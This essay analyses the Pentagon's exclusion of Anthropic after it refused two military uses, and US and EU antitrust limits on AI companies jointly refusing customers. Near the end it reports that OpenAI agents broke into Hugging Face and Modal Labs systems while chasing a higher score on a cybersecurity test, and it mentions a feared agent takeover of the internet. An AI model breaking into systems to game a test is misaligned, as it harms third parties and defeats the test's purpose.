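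According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not to punish it for its views on AI regulation.

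The incidents in which Claude declined a task are weaker evidence than they may seem. The government's briefs in California repeatedly raised a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

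Two of the judges had also worried at the May hearing that Claude might behave unpredictably. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are just as opaque, but Anthropic differed in insisting on limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the exclusion on that ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that a vendor able to withhold access to critical technology, or put conditions on it, can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

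This argument has some force, because a commander who plans around a system needs to know that it will work during the operation, without a dispute with the seller over what the contract allows. But this is a much better reason to avoid buying Claude for such plans, or to buy from several suppliers, than to keep contractors from using Claude. It is also unclear how Anthropic could have withheld anything, since it could not alter or switch off a model that the department had already deployed.

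Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the majority had given the Secretary nearly unchecked power over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

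The full court had not decided on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the panel. As of early December, Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit panel's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's own systems, including the parts that contractors build or run.

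### What the refusal cost

Losing the contract itself cost Anthropic little. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue (the income of a recent period scaled up to a full year), which was about $14 billion in February. The chance to supply the military in later years may have been worth more, as it was for Palantir.

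The government's punishment threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the contract itself. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. LightSource reported that some defense contractors began to drop Claude in early March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of possible "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It also warned that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warnings show that Anthropic took the threat seriously but not that the losses occurred.

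Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of a large loss. Its annualized revenue grew from $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June, according to Particle News, and passed $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Weiss Ratings cautions that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its competitors count only their own share, which makes Anthropic's totals look larger by comparison. Even after a generous correction for this, its growth would still be very fast.

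Anthropic's revenue figures do not prove that the refusal paid for itself. Demand for its models grew so fast in these months that the company struggled to find enough computing power, and most of that demand had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Without the dispute, the company might have grown faster. Lin blocked the harshest measures on March 26, a month after Hegseth announced them, so nobody knows what a full boycott by military contractors would have done. The figures do show that Anthropic could afford the refusal while a court protected it.

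The February refusal may also hurt Anthropic later. In June the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control affecting its models. It is unclear whether the control was related to the refusal. But a company that sells advanced AI needs the government's goodwill for many things besides military contracts, and officials who resent a refusal can act on it without saying so.

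### What the refusal gained

Anthropic did gain users. On the weekend after the ultimatum, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, while people on social media urged each other to cancel ChatGPT. This was probably worth less to Anthropic than it would have been to OpenAI. In January, more than 80% of Anthropic's business came from companies, and a company choosing an AI supplier has more to lose from a quarrel with the government than someone choosing an app.

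The refusal also brought Anthropic allies who are hard to win in other ways. The friends of the court who supported it in Washington included competitors' staff, retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and several technology trade associations. Many of them had no stake in AI safety. They objected to how the government treated a contractor, which is a separate issue from whether the two limits were wise. Most of them would probably not have supported Anthropic if the department had only cancelled the contract.

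It is harder to say whether the refusal prevented any harm. It should keep Claude out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as long as the department honored the contract during the phase-out, which Anthropic could not check. It did not stop the department from seeking the same services elsewhere. The public argument about the two limits also reached Congress, where members have introduced bills that would write both limits into law. If one of the bills passes, that may be the largest effect of the refusal.

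### The customers Anthropic cut off without a fight

Anthropic has also refused a group of customers whose business was probably worth more than the Pentagon agreement, which could have paid $100 million a year. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. This meant a Chinese group could no longer get around the restrictions by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Amodei estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, while another Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that it was in the low hundreds of millions.

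The executive also conceded that some of the business would go to competitors. Nobody expected to avoid this leakage, because a Chinese company can use a Chinese model or look for another foreign supplier. Amodei justified the decision partly as a way to defend America's lead in AI, even against the company's short-term interest, and mentioned it alongside Anthropic's support for strong export controls on chips. The refusal can serve that purpose even if the customer still gets AI, as long as that AI is worse or more expensive.

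The government did not punish Anthropic for cutting off these customers, since it also wanted to keep American technology from them. A refusal can therefore cost a company a great deal of revenue and still be politically safe. Refusing the Pentagon was dangerous mostly because the Pentagon could issue orders to Anthropic's other customers as well as take its own money elsewhere.

### Does refusing alone fail?

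Whether a refusal succeeds depends on its aim. Anthropic seems to have kept its own product out of two uses, and it could afford to. But its refusal could not by itself have kept the military from those uses, because the department could buy from OpenAI the same day. Google's withdrawal from Maven had the same limit. It spared Google's engineers from working on drone footage, but the program continued.

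Anthropic's case is also a limited guide to whether other companies could afford to refuse. Its product was growing extremely fast, most of its customers were private businesses, and only a small share of its revenue was at stake. Google was in an even safer position in 2018. A start-up that sells mainly to the military would be risking its whole business. Anthropic also had mixed results in court, so a company thinking about refusing now has to consider a precedent that did not exist in February. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it, the department may treat a supplier's insistence on a usage limit as grounds for excluding that supplier from its systems.

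Adding one term to the earlier model gives an estimate of the effect on other companies' decisions. Suppose the customer punishes any company that refuses, at a cost of t, whether or not a competitor takes the contract. A company that refuses while its competitor bids now loses r + t instead of r. It will refuse alone only if bidding would be worse, which means (g − h − r)/2 < −(r + t), or h > g + r + 2t. With the earlier values of 200 for g and 150 for r, a company refuses alone when h exceeds 350 if there is no punishment, and when h exceeds 550 if the punishment costs 100. Each extra million of punishment raises this threshold by two million, because a company that refuses is certain to be punished, while one that bids has only an even chance of making the sale.

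Punishment therefore discourages refusal more than its cost alone would suggest, and it mostly affects companies that have not yet had to choose. A company with an h of 400 would have refused alone before February 2026 but would sell afterwards. It would then have more reason to want a law, provided the customer does not also punish those who lobby for one. Anthropic's refusal is a poor guide to what these companies will do. Hegseth had told Anthropic three days in advance what refusing would bring, and it refused anyway, so it must have had a very high h or expected the courts to rescue it.

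## Why competitors may not simply agree to refuse

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to hold out with Anthropic in February 2026, as the Just Security commentary urged, the four companies could well have broken US antitrust law, even if their purpose was good.

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business, since a buyer who signs with one seller often stops buying from the others. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Courts work through a case in this order:

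1. Did separate companies make an agreement? If each acted by its own decision, Section 1 does not apply, whatever the effect on the market.
2. Is the agreement of a kind that is per se illegal? If so, the companies lose, and the court will not consider their reasons or the effects.
3. If not, does it harm competition more than it helps? This is the rule of reason, under which courts decide most US antitrust cases.

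The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges for antitrust violations, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for a person, though it usually reserves them for price fixing, bid rigging and market division. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. The federal government can claim triple damages too when it is the injured buyer, so if companies agreed to refuse the Pentagon, the government could both prosecute them and sue for its own losses.

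### Refusing separately

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer acting alone may choose its customers, and may announce in advance whom it will refuse, as long as it is not trying to build a monopoly. Colgate, a soap maker, had told shops what prices to charge for its products and cut off those that charged less. The Court upheld the dismissal of criminal charges against it. Anthropic's two limits on military use and its decision to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies are refusals of this kind.

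Several companies may also refuse the same customer, as long as they have not agreed to do so. Acting alike, even knowing what the others are doing, is not in itself an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban Baltimore cinema had asked the major film distributors for first-run films, and all of them refused. The Supreme Court let the jury's verdict for the distributors stand. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse, because downtown cinemas drew larger audiences and paid more.

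*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to sue over alleged agreements between competitors. Customers had accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel behavior alone is not enough.

But plaintiffs can prove an agreement without a signed document or a recorded conversation. In the 1930s the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, and each letter listed all eight as recipients. He asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for the distributors' best films and stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied, and no witness testified that they had discussed it with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court still found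 an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. Each also knew that it would lose business if it complied alone and would profit if they all did.

The two cinema cases fit the two-company model from earlier. A company whose own cost from the sale (h) is 400 refuses whatever its competitor does. If two such companies turn down the same contract, each has an independent reason, like the distributors in Baltimore. A company with an h of 120 would gain 80 by taking the contract while its competitor refused. If two of those companies both refuse, a court would ask why each gave up the money, and the obvious answer is a mutual understanding. Antitrust lawyers call such evidence a plus factor. A company with an h of 250 is much like the Texas distributors, since it does better by refusing only if the other company refuses too.

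So the companies that most need an agreement are also the ones whose behavior most easily suggests one. Courts cannot observe h and would have to rely on emails, board papers and the order of events. Such evidence would favor Anthropic, because its contracts included its limits before the dispute began and it kept them when its competitors signed.

### Which joint refusals are illegal outright

The classic per se offenses are fixing prices, dividing up customers or territories, and limiting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, defines output restrictions to include agreements that limit the development or availability of a product. A pact not to supply surveillance agencies fits that description. A lawyer would see a pact that let only the most careful company supply them as dividing up customers, even though it might look safer.

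In the 1930s, American dress designers had no effective legal protection against copying, so they formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed pledges to cooperate. The Guild inspected shops, held hearings on whether dresses were copies, and fined members who broke its rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order against this group boycott without regard to whether it was reasonable. Even if copying were illegal in every state, the Court held, private companies could not combine to stop it. AI companies therefore could not excuse a joint refusal by showing that the customer was breaking the law.

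The Court later narrowed the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without explanation. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal. It reserved that treatment for boycotts by companies that had market power or controlled something a competitor needed, and that had no plausible claim to be making the market more efficient.

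A year later the Court went further in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*. Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The Court said it had generally reserved the per se rule for companies with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. It declined to apply the rule to the dentists but still found their refusal unlawful after a brief look at the facts. It rejected their argument that insurers would make bad decisions and endanger patients.

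AI companies that jointly refused the Pentagon would not be trying to ruin a competitor, so these two cases give them a reasonable argument that courts should apply the rule of reason. Felstead adds that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. But a joint refusal works only if it includes every company able to do the job, and such a group has market power, which would weaken its legal defense.

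### The lawyers who refused to work for the government

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In the early 1980s, the District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it to defend poor people charged with crimes. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. In 1983, after the mayor told them there was no money for a raise, they agreed to take no new cases until the District paid more.

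About 90% of the regular lawyers stopped accepting cases on September 6. Within ten days, officials believed the criminal justice system was close to collapse. Two weeks after the boycott began, the city council unanimously raised the rate to $35.

An FTC administrative judge found that the lawyers had done what the agency accused them of, but wanted to dismiss the case because city officials seemed to think the raise was a good thing. The FTC disagreed, finding that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, and ordered the lawyers not to repeat it.

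In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Ass'n*, the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the lawyers' old rates were unreasonably low, that the raise gave poor defendants better representation, and that without the boycott there would have been no raise for years. The justices unanimously held that none of this excused the agreement and that the First Amendment did not protect the boycott. Six of them also held that the boycott was per se illegal, so the FTC did not have to prove the lawyers had market power. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed that the First Amendment gave no automatic immunity but objected to the per se rule.

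Much of the opinion would apply to AI companies and the Pentagon. The Court adopted the view that competitors who jointly hold out for their own terms restrain trade, and that the government's reason for buying is irrelevant. In a footnote, it refused to protect boycotts based on sincere constitutional concerns, because government contractors could then escape antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations". AI companies that jointly refused to support mass surveillance because they thought it unconstitutional would be relying on such a theory.

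The lawyers' case differs in one important way, because the lawyers wanted more money while AI companies would be giving up revenue. The Court described the lawyers' boycott as a restraint on price as well as output, so a judge who sympathized with the companies could confine the precedent to boycotts for economic gain. However, like the lawyers' boycott, the joint stand that Just Security urged would have used combined leverage to win better terms from a government buyer, though the terms would have been about autonomous weapons instead of hourly rates.

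### Whether safety counts as a reason

If a court applied the rule of reason, the companies could explain why they refused, but the explanation would have to concern competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended an ethical rule that kept its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts.

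The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers. It applied this to safety and quality as well as price, because buyers do better on all three when they can choose between sellers. On that view, competition is working as intended when the Pentagon looks for a supplier with fewer restrictions. But while the Pentagon gets what it wants, the people its systems watch or target have no say in the purchase.

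Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a dangerous bridge mostly harms the people who use it, while the harms from frontier AI could be catastrophic and fall largely on people who took no part in the sale. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to offer any given student about the same amount. A federal appeals court refused to condemn the agreement after only a quick review and told the trial judge to weigh its social benefits, including wider access for poorer students. But the universities were charities, and the benefits went to their own customers.

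*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is more encouraging. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality, and the merchants sued for lost business. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, which sought to change government policy as well as the merchants' behavior.

In the lawyers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the Claiborne County boycotters were customers who wanted no special advantage for themselves. Their protection does not cover competitors who stand to gain financially when competition in the boycotted market weakens. AI companies could argue that they too would be giving something up to defend other people's rights, but in the two-company model, the companies that want an agreement do gain financially, because refusing together spares them a costly contest. They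 gain even without a higher price, and that gain is why they want the agreement, so a plaintiff could use their own statements as evidence.

### Four ways to coordinate a refusal

In a 2025 paper, Felstead analyzes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for AI developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. He finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. The same is true of agreements to refuse customers. The table ranks four designs from least to most risky.

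| Design | Is there an agreement? | Legal risk | What keeps companies to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public refusals | No, if each company has its own reasons | Low | Only each company's own judgment |
| A public promise to refuse if competitors do | Not until a competitor responds | Moderate, from the FTC at first | Fear that the others will stop refusing |
| A shared outside evaluator | Probably, through contracts that depend on each other | High, but with a case for the rule of reason | The evaluator's decisions |
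| A signed common code | Yes, in writing | Highest, with per se treatment a real possibility | Contract terms and penalties |

Companies can refuse customers separately, with each publishing and applying its own limits. Public pressure to adopt the same limits is not an agreement between companies, and a company can copy a competitor's policy because it thinks the policy is right. Companies should not discuss with each other which customers they plan to refuse, since a plaintiff could use those conversations to argue that their policies matched because they had agreed on them.

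An AI company might announce that it will refuse a certain customer if its competitors do the same. If no competitor accepts the offer, there is no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. But the FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has used this power against invitations to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts on a call the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only real competitor. The FTC brought a case over these remarks, and Valassis settled in 2006. Companies have generally settled such cases, so it is unclear whether courts would accept the FTC's theory.

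Anthropic's offer to slow down if other developers verifiably did so is conditional in the same way as the Valassis remarks, but it is easier to defend because Anthropic was also addressing governments and the public on a policy question and did not mention prices. The legal risk is greater if competitors respond. If three companies refused a customer soon after a fourth publicly proposed doing so, *Interstate Circuit* would let a court treat their refusals as acceptance of the proposal.

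OpenAI made a related promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Felstead considers the promise to stop competing lawful on its own, since OpenAI could do that without anyone's consent. But the other project would have to accept the help, and that could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. The charter is also so vague about when the promise applies that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

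Each company could sign a separate contract with an independent evaluator, promising to refuse any customer or use that the evaluator judges too dangerous. The companies would never have to negotiate with each other. Felstead thinks a similar arrangement for pauses is easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the evaluator applies objective tests and has no discretion. He compares it with industries such as college sports, where competitors must agree on some rules to have a product.

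That comparison is weaker for refused customers. Sports teams need common rules to play each other, but an AI company can sell to an army without its competitors' cooperation. It is also harder to test objectively whether a customer is too dangerous than whether a model is. Each company would sign only because the others were signing, so a court could find a single agreement among them, with the evaluator in the middle, much as a court found one among the Texas distributors.

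In a **signed common code**, the companies would promise each other not to serve a particular customer or allow a particular use. The agreement itself would not be in doubt, so the companies would have to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and then to accept a justification that *Professional Engineers* seems to rule out. A code that only required each company to publish its own limits would be much safer legally, because the companies would still decide separately whom to refuse. Most joint safety research would also be much safer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead thinks that most cooperation of this kind would survive a lawsuit, though the risk of one may still put companies off.

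A pact needs features that also make it easy to prove. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify other companies, verification and consequences for cheating would all help a pause work, but would also establish that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The penalty that companies with an h of 120 need would be in a contract, and the trust that companies with an h of 250 need would come from exchanging information. The Fashion Originators' Guild had inspectors, hearings and fines, and its efficiency strengthened the case against it.

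If the companies kept the pact secret, they would be more tempted to cheat, and a court that discovered the secrecy would probably take it as a sign of guilt. A statute requiring the refusal avoids these problems, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave access to more than 40 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that this program, Project Glasswing, could count as a joint refusal to deal, which may be per se illegal. She noted that Google could secure its products before smaller competitors had the same chance, and that nobody outside knew how Anthropic had chosen the members. She also noted that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and the large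 harms it feared did not follow.

Singh's argument is strongest where the members share information with each other and keep it from competitors. It is weaker against the restricted release itself, because under *Colgate* Anthropic could decide alone who got its model, unless the members took part in excluding others.

### The European version

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it applies to AI companies based outside the EU if their conduct affects trade within it. The prohibition covers informal understandings and even agreements that the companies never carry out (Hua and Belfield, 2021). It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

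The EU distinguishes agreements that restrict competition by object from those that do so by effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that the authorities need not prove any effect. This category includes limits on output or sales, and exchanges of information that make competitors' behavior less uncertain. Privately telling a competitor which government contracts you will refuse could be enough to qualify.

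Unlike the American per se rule, the European rule always leaves the companies a way to justify themselves, though few manage it when the restriction is by object. Under Article 101(3), the companies have to prove four things:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- the restriction is indispensable to achieving it
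- the agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products

Hua and Belfield treat ethical and safety improvements as benefits that can count here, and they expect carefully structured cooperation between AI companies to be lawful. They were mostly writing about cooperation such as joint research and common standards, which gives customers a better product. A joint refusal is harder to justify. The companies could probably show that the agreement was indispensable by pointing to what happened when Anthropic refused alone. But the refused customer gets no product, and the people whom the refusal protects may not be consumers of AI in the sense that the article requires. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a joint refusal succeeds only by eliminating competition for that customer.

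Hua and Belfield mention another possible route. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that a rule of the Dutch bar fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. The bar had public powers, which AI companies do not have.

### Texas v. BlackRock

A current American case may show how courts treat competitors who cooperate for a public purpose. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest investment managers. The states claimed that the managers had used their shares in coal companies to push for lower coal production, and that this raised prices. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the complaint cited the managers' membership of the climate groups Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative and Climate Action 100+ as evidence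 of an agreement.

The Justice Department and the FTC told the court that Section 1 applies fully to coordinated restraints with environmental or social aims, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*.

In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the main antitrust claims go ahead. He found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement in the complaint, including parallel conduct such as the managers joining a climate initiative at around the same time. He counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a plus factor. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), he also relied on their matching public commitments, their meetings with coal executives and how they voted their shares.

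This should worry AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share safety information. If the two refused the same customer, a plaintiff could cite their shared moral reasons as evidence of a conspiracy. AI companies would also be restricting their own sales, whereas the asset managers were one step removed from the coal market because they did not mine coal.

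But the ruling does not establish that the investment managers agreed to anything, because at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible. State Street called the states' claim a "new and dangerous antitrust theory", as ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported, and BlackRock called it absurd. The states also allege that coal output fell and prices rose between 2019 and 2022. A plaintiff would find it harder to show such an effect if AI companies refused a single surveillance contract.

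Vanguard settled in February 2026, before the case was decided. It denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $29.5 million. It also promised that for five years it would not press companies to cut emissions, and that it would leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor group. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (2026) then permanently ended the case against it. An AI company in the same position might have to leave safety groups as well as pay.

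In March, BlackRock and State Street asked the judge to throw out some of the remaining claims, and the states opposed this in April. In the latest reported step, a May 5 brief, the two managers argued that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and what households pay for electricity, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

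Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who brought the BlackRock case, is about to leave office and has been dropping some of his lawsuits. His successor, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of them and has signaled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). Even if Johnson withdrew Texas from the BlackRock case, the other states could continue it.

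## Asking the government for permission to agree

Companies that want to jointly refuse a customer could first ask an antitrust agency whether it objects to their plan. They could also ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, a statute that shields specified cooperation from antitrust law. An exemption could protect them more, because the agency can promise only that it will not sue, while a statute can also stop states, customers and competitors from suing.

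### Letters from the antitrust agencies

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to review a plan before carrying it out. The division replies in a business review letter, stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The request and the reply both become public. The division can change its mind later, although according to its rules it has never brought criminal charges over a plan that a company had fully disclosed.

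In April 2020 the division took only days to clear a plan by McKesson, Cardinal Health and other distributors to work with the government on getting masks and gowns to hospitals. Those distributors wanted to supply more of a scarce product, but companies that planned to withhold a product from a willing buyer would be asking the division to approve something it normally opposes.

The FTC gives advisory opinions in much the same way. The commissioners answer questions that are new or of wide public interest. The staff may answer others, but their answers don't bind the commissioners. If the Commission withdraws its own opinion, it will not act against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct it covered.

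A letter from either agency would mainly remove the threat of prosecution. It would not have stopped Texas and ten other states from suing BlackRock, nor would it stop a customer from suing for triple damages.

The agencies could also publish general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A Lawfare article proposes that they reinstate and update these guidelines to signal that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies that test each other's models, but it would do little for companies that refuse a customer together, since that is not research.

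### Statutes that already shield some cooperation

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress later extended it to joint production and standard-setting. Courts must judge ventures under the act by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can generally collect only actual losses instead of three times that amount.

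The act does not protect most agreements that restrict output. It excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products, and most limits on research they do outside the venture. Two AI companies could therefore use it to build a shared safety test, but not to agree that neither would sell to a surveillance agency or that both would stop training larger models.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them. OpenAI could warn Anthropic that a group of hackers was misusing its models, and Anthropic could then decide by itself to close the group's accounts. But the act does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. It also expired in September 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term, and Congress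 revived it several weeks later with a short extension, so a company has to check that it is in force before relying on it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, comes closest to what AI companies would need. It lets the President bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defense. The process has several steps:

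1. The President, or an official acting for the President, finds a possible direct threat to national defense or preparedness.
2. A federal agency sponsors the agreement, and a federal official chairs the meetings at which the companies work it out.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts for up to five years unless the government renews it.

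A company that acts within such an agreement has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases. The Maritime Administration has long used section 708 to arrange commercial shipping for the military, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to keep AI models away from people planning cyberattacks could plausibly qualify.

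Congress has also granted one industry an antitrust exemption for a moral purpose. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 let broadcasters agree for three years on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm done by violence on television, and the main networks issued joint standards in 1992. This is perhaps the nearest precedent for a narrow AI safety exemption. It too excluded any joint action that resulted in a boycott.

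| Tool | What it protects against | Agreement to slow development | Joint refusal of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | Possible, if the department is willing | Possible but unlikely |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC | Possible, if the FTC is willing | Possible but unlikely |
| Research and production act | Per se treatment and triple damages | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
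| Cybersecurity act of 2015 | All federal antitrust cases, for sharing threat information | Not covered | Excluded |
| Section 708 | All federal antitrust cases | Possible, if the President wants it | Possible, if the President wants it |

### No exemptions to ask for in Europe

Before 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. The EU then abolished this system, and companies now judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions in Article 101(3). According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Brussels has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability.

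The Commission's 2023 guidelines count respect for human rights as a sustainability goal, so AI companies might try to present limits on surveillance as a sustainability standard. They would probably fail, because the safe harbour requires either that the companies' combined market share be no more than 20%, or that the standard not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Frontier developers' combined share is far larger, and a refused customer gets no product at all. The companies could ask for one of the informal letters the Commission still writes about new legal questions, but it would not bind national authorities or courts.

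### How Anthropic came to ask

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training or delay a release on its own if its safety measures did not keep up with what its models could do. In February 2026, the month of its confrontation with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. It still refused to allow two military uses of its product, so in the earlier model's terms it was willing to refuse a customer alone but no longer willing to pause alone.

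In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its internal research group, the Anthropic Institute, published the offer in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to be able to slow AI development or stop it for a time, and that it planned to help build the systems a credible pause would need.

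OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. This approach avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that follows a government's rule needs no agreement with its competitors. It also means OpenAI doesn't have to do anything until a government acts.

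A security incident in July narrowed the gap between the two companies. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which provide services to AI developers, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

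On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its new Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

### What Amodei asked for in September

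In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

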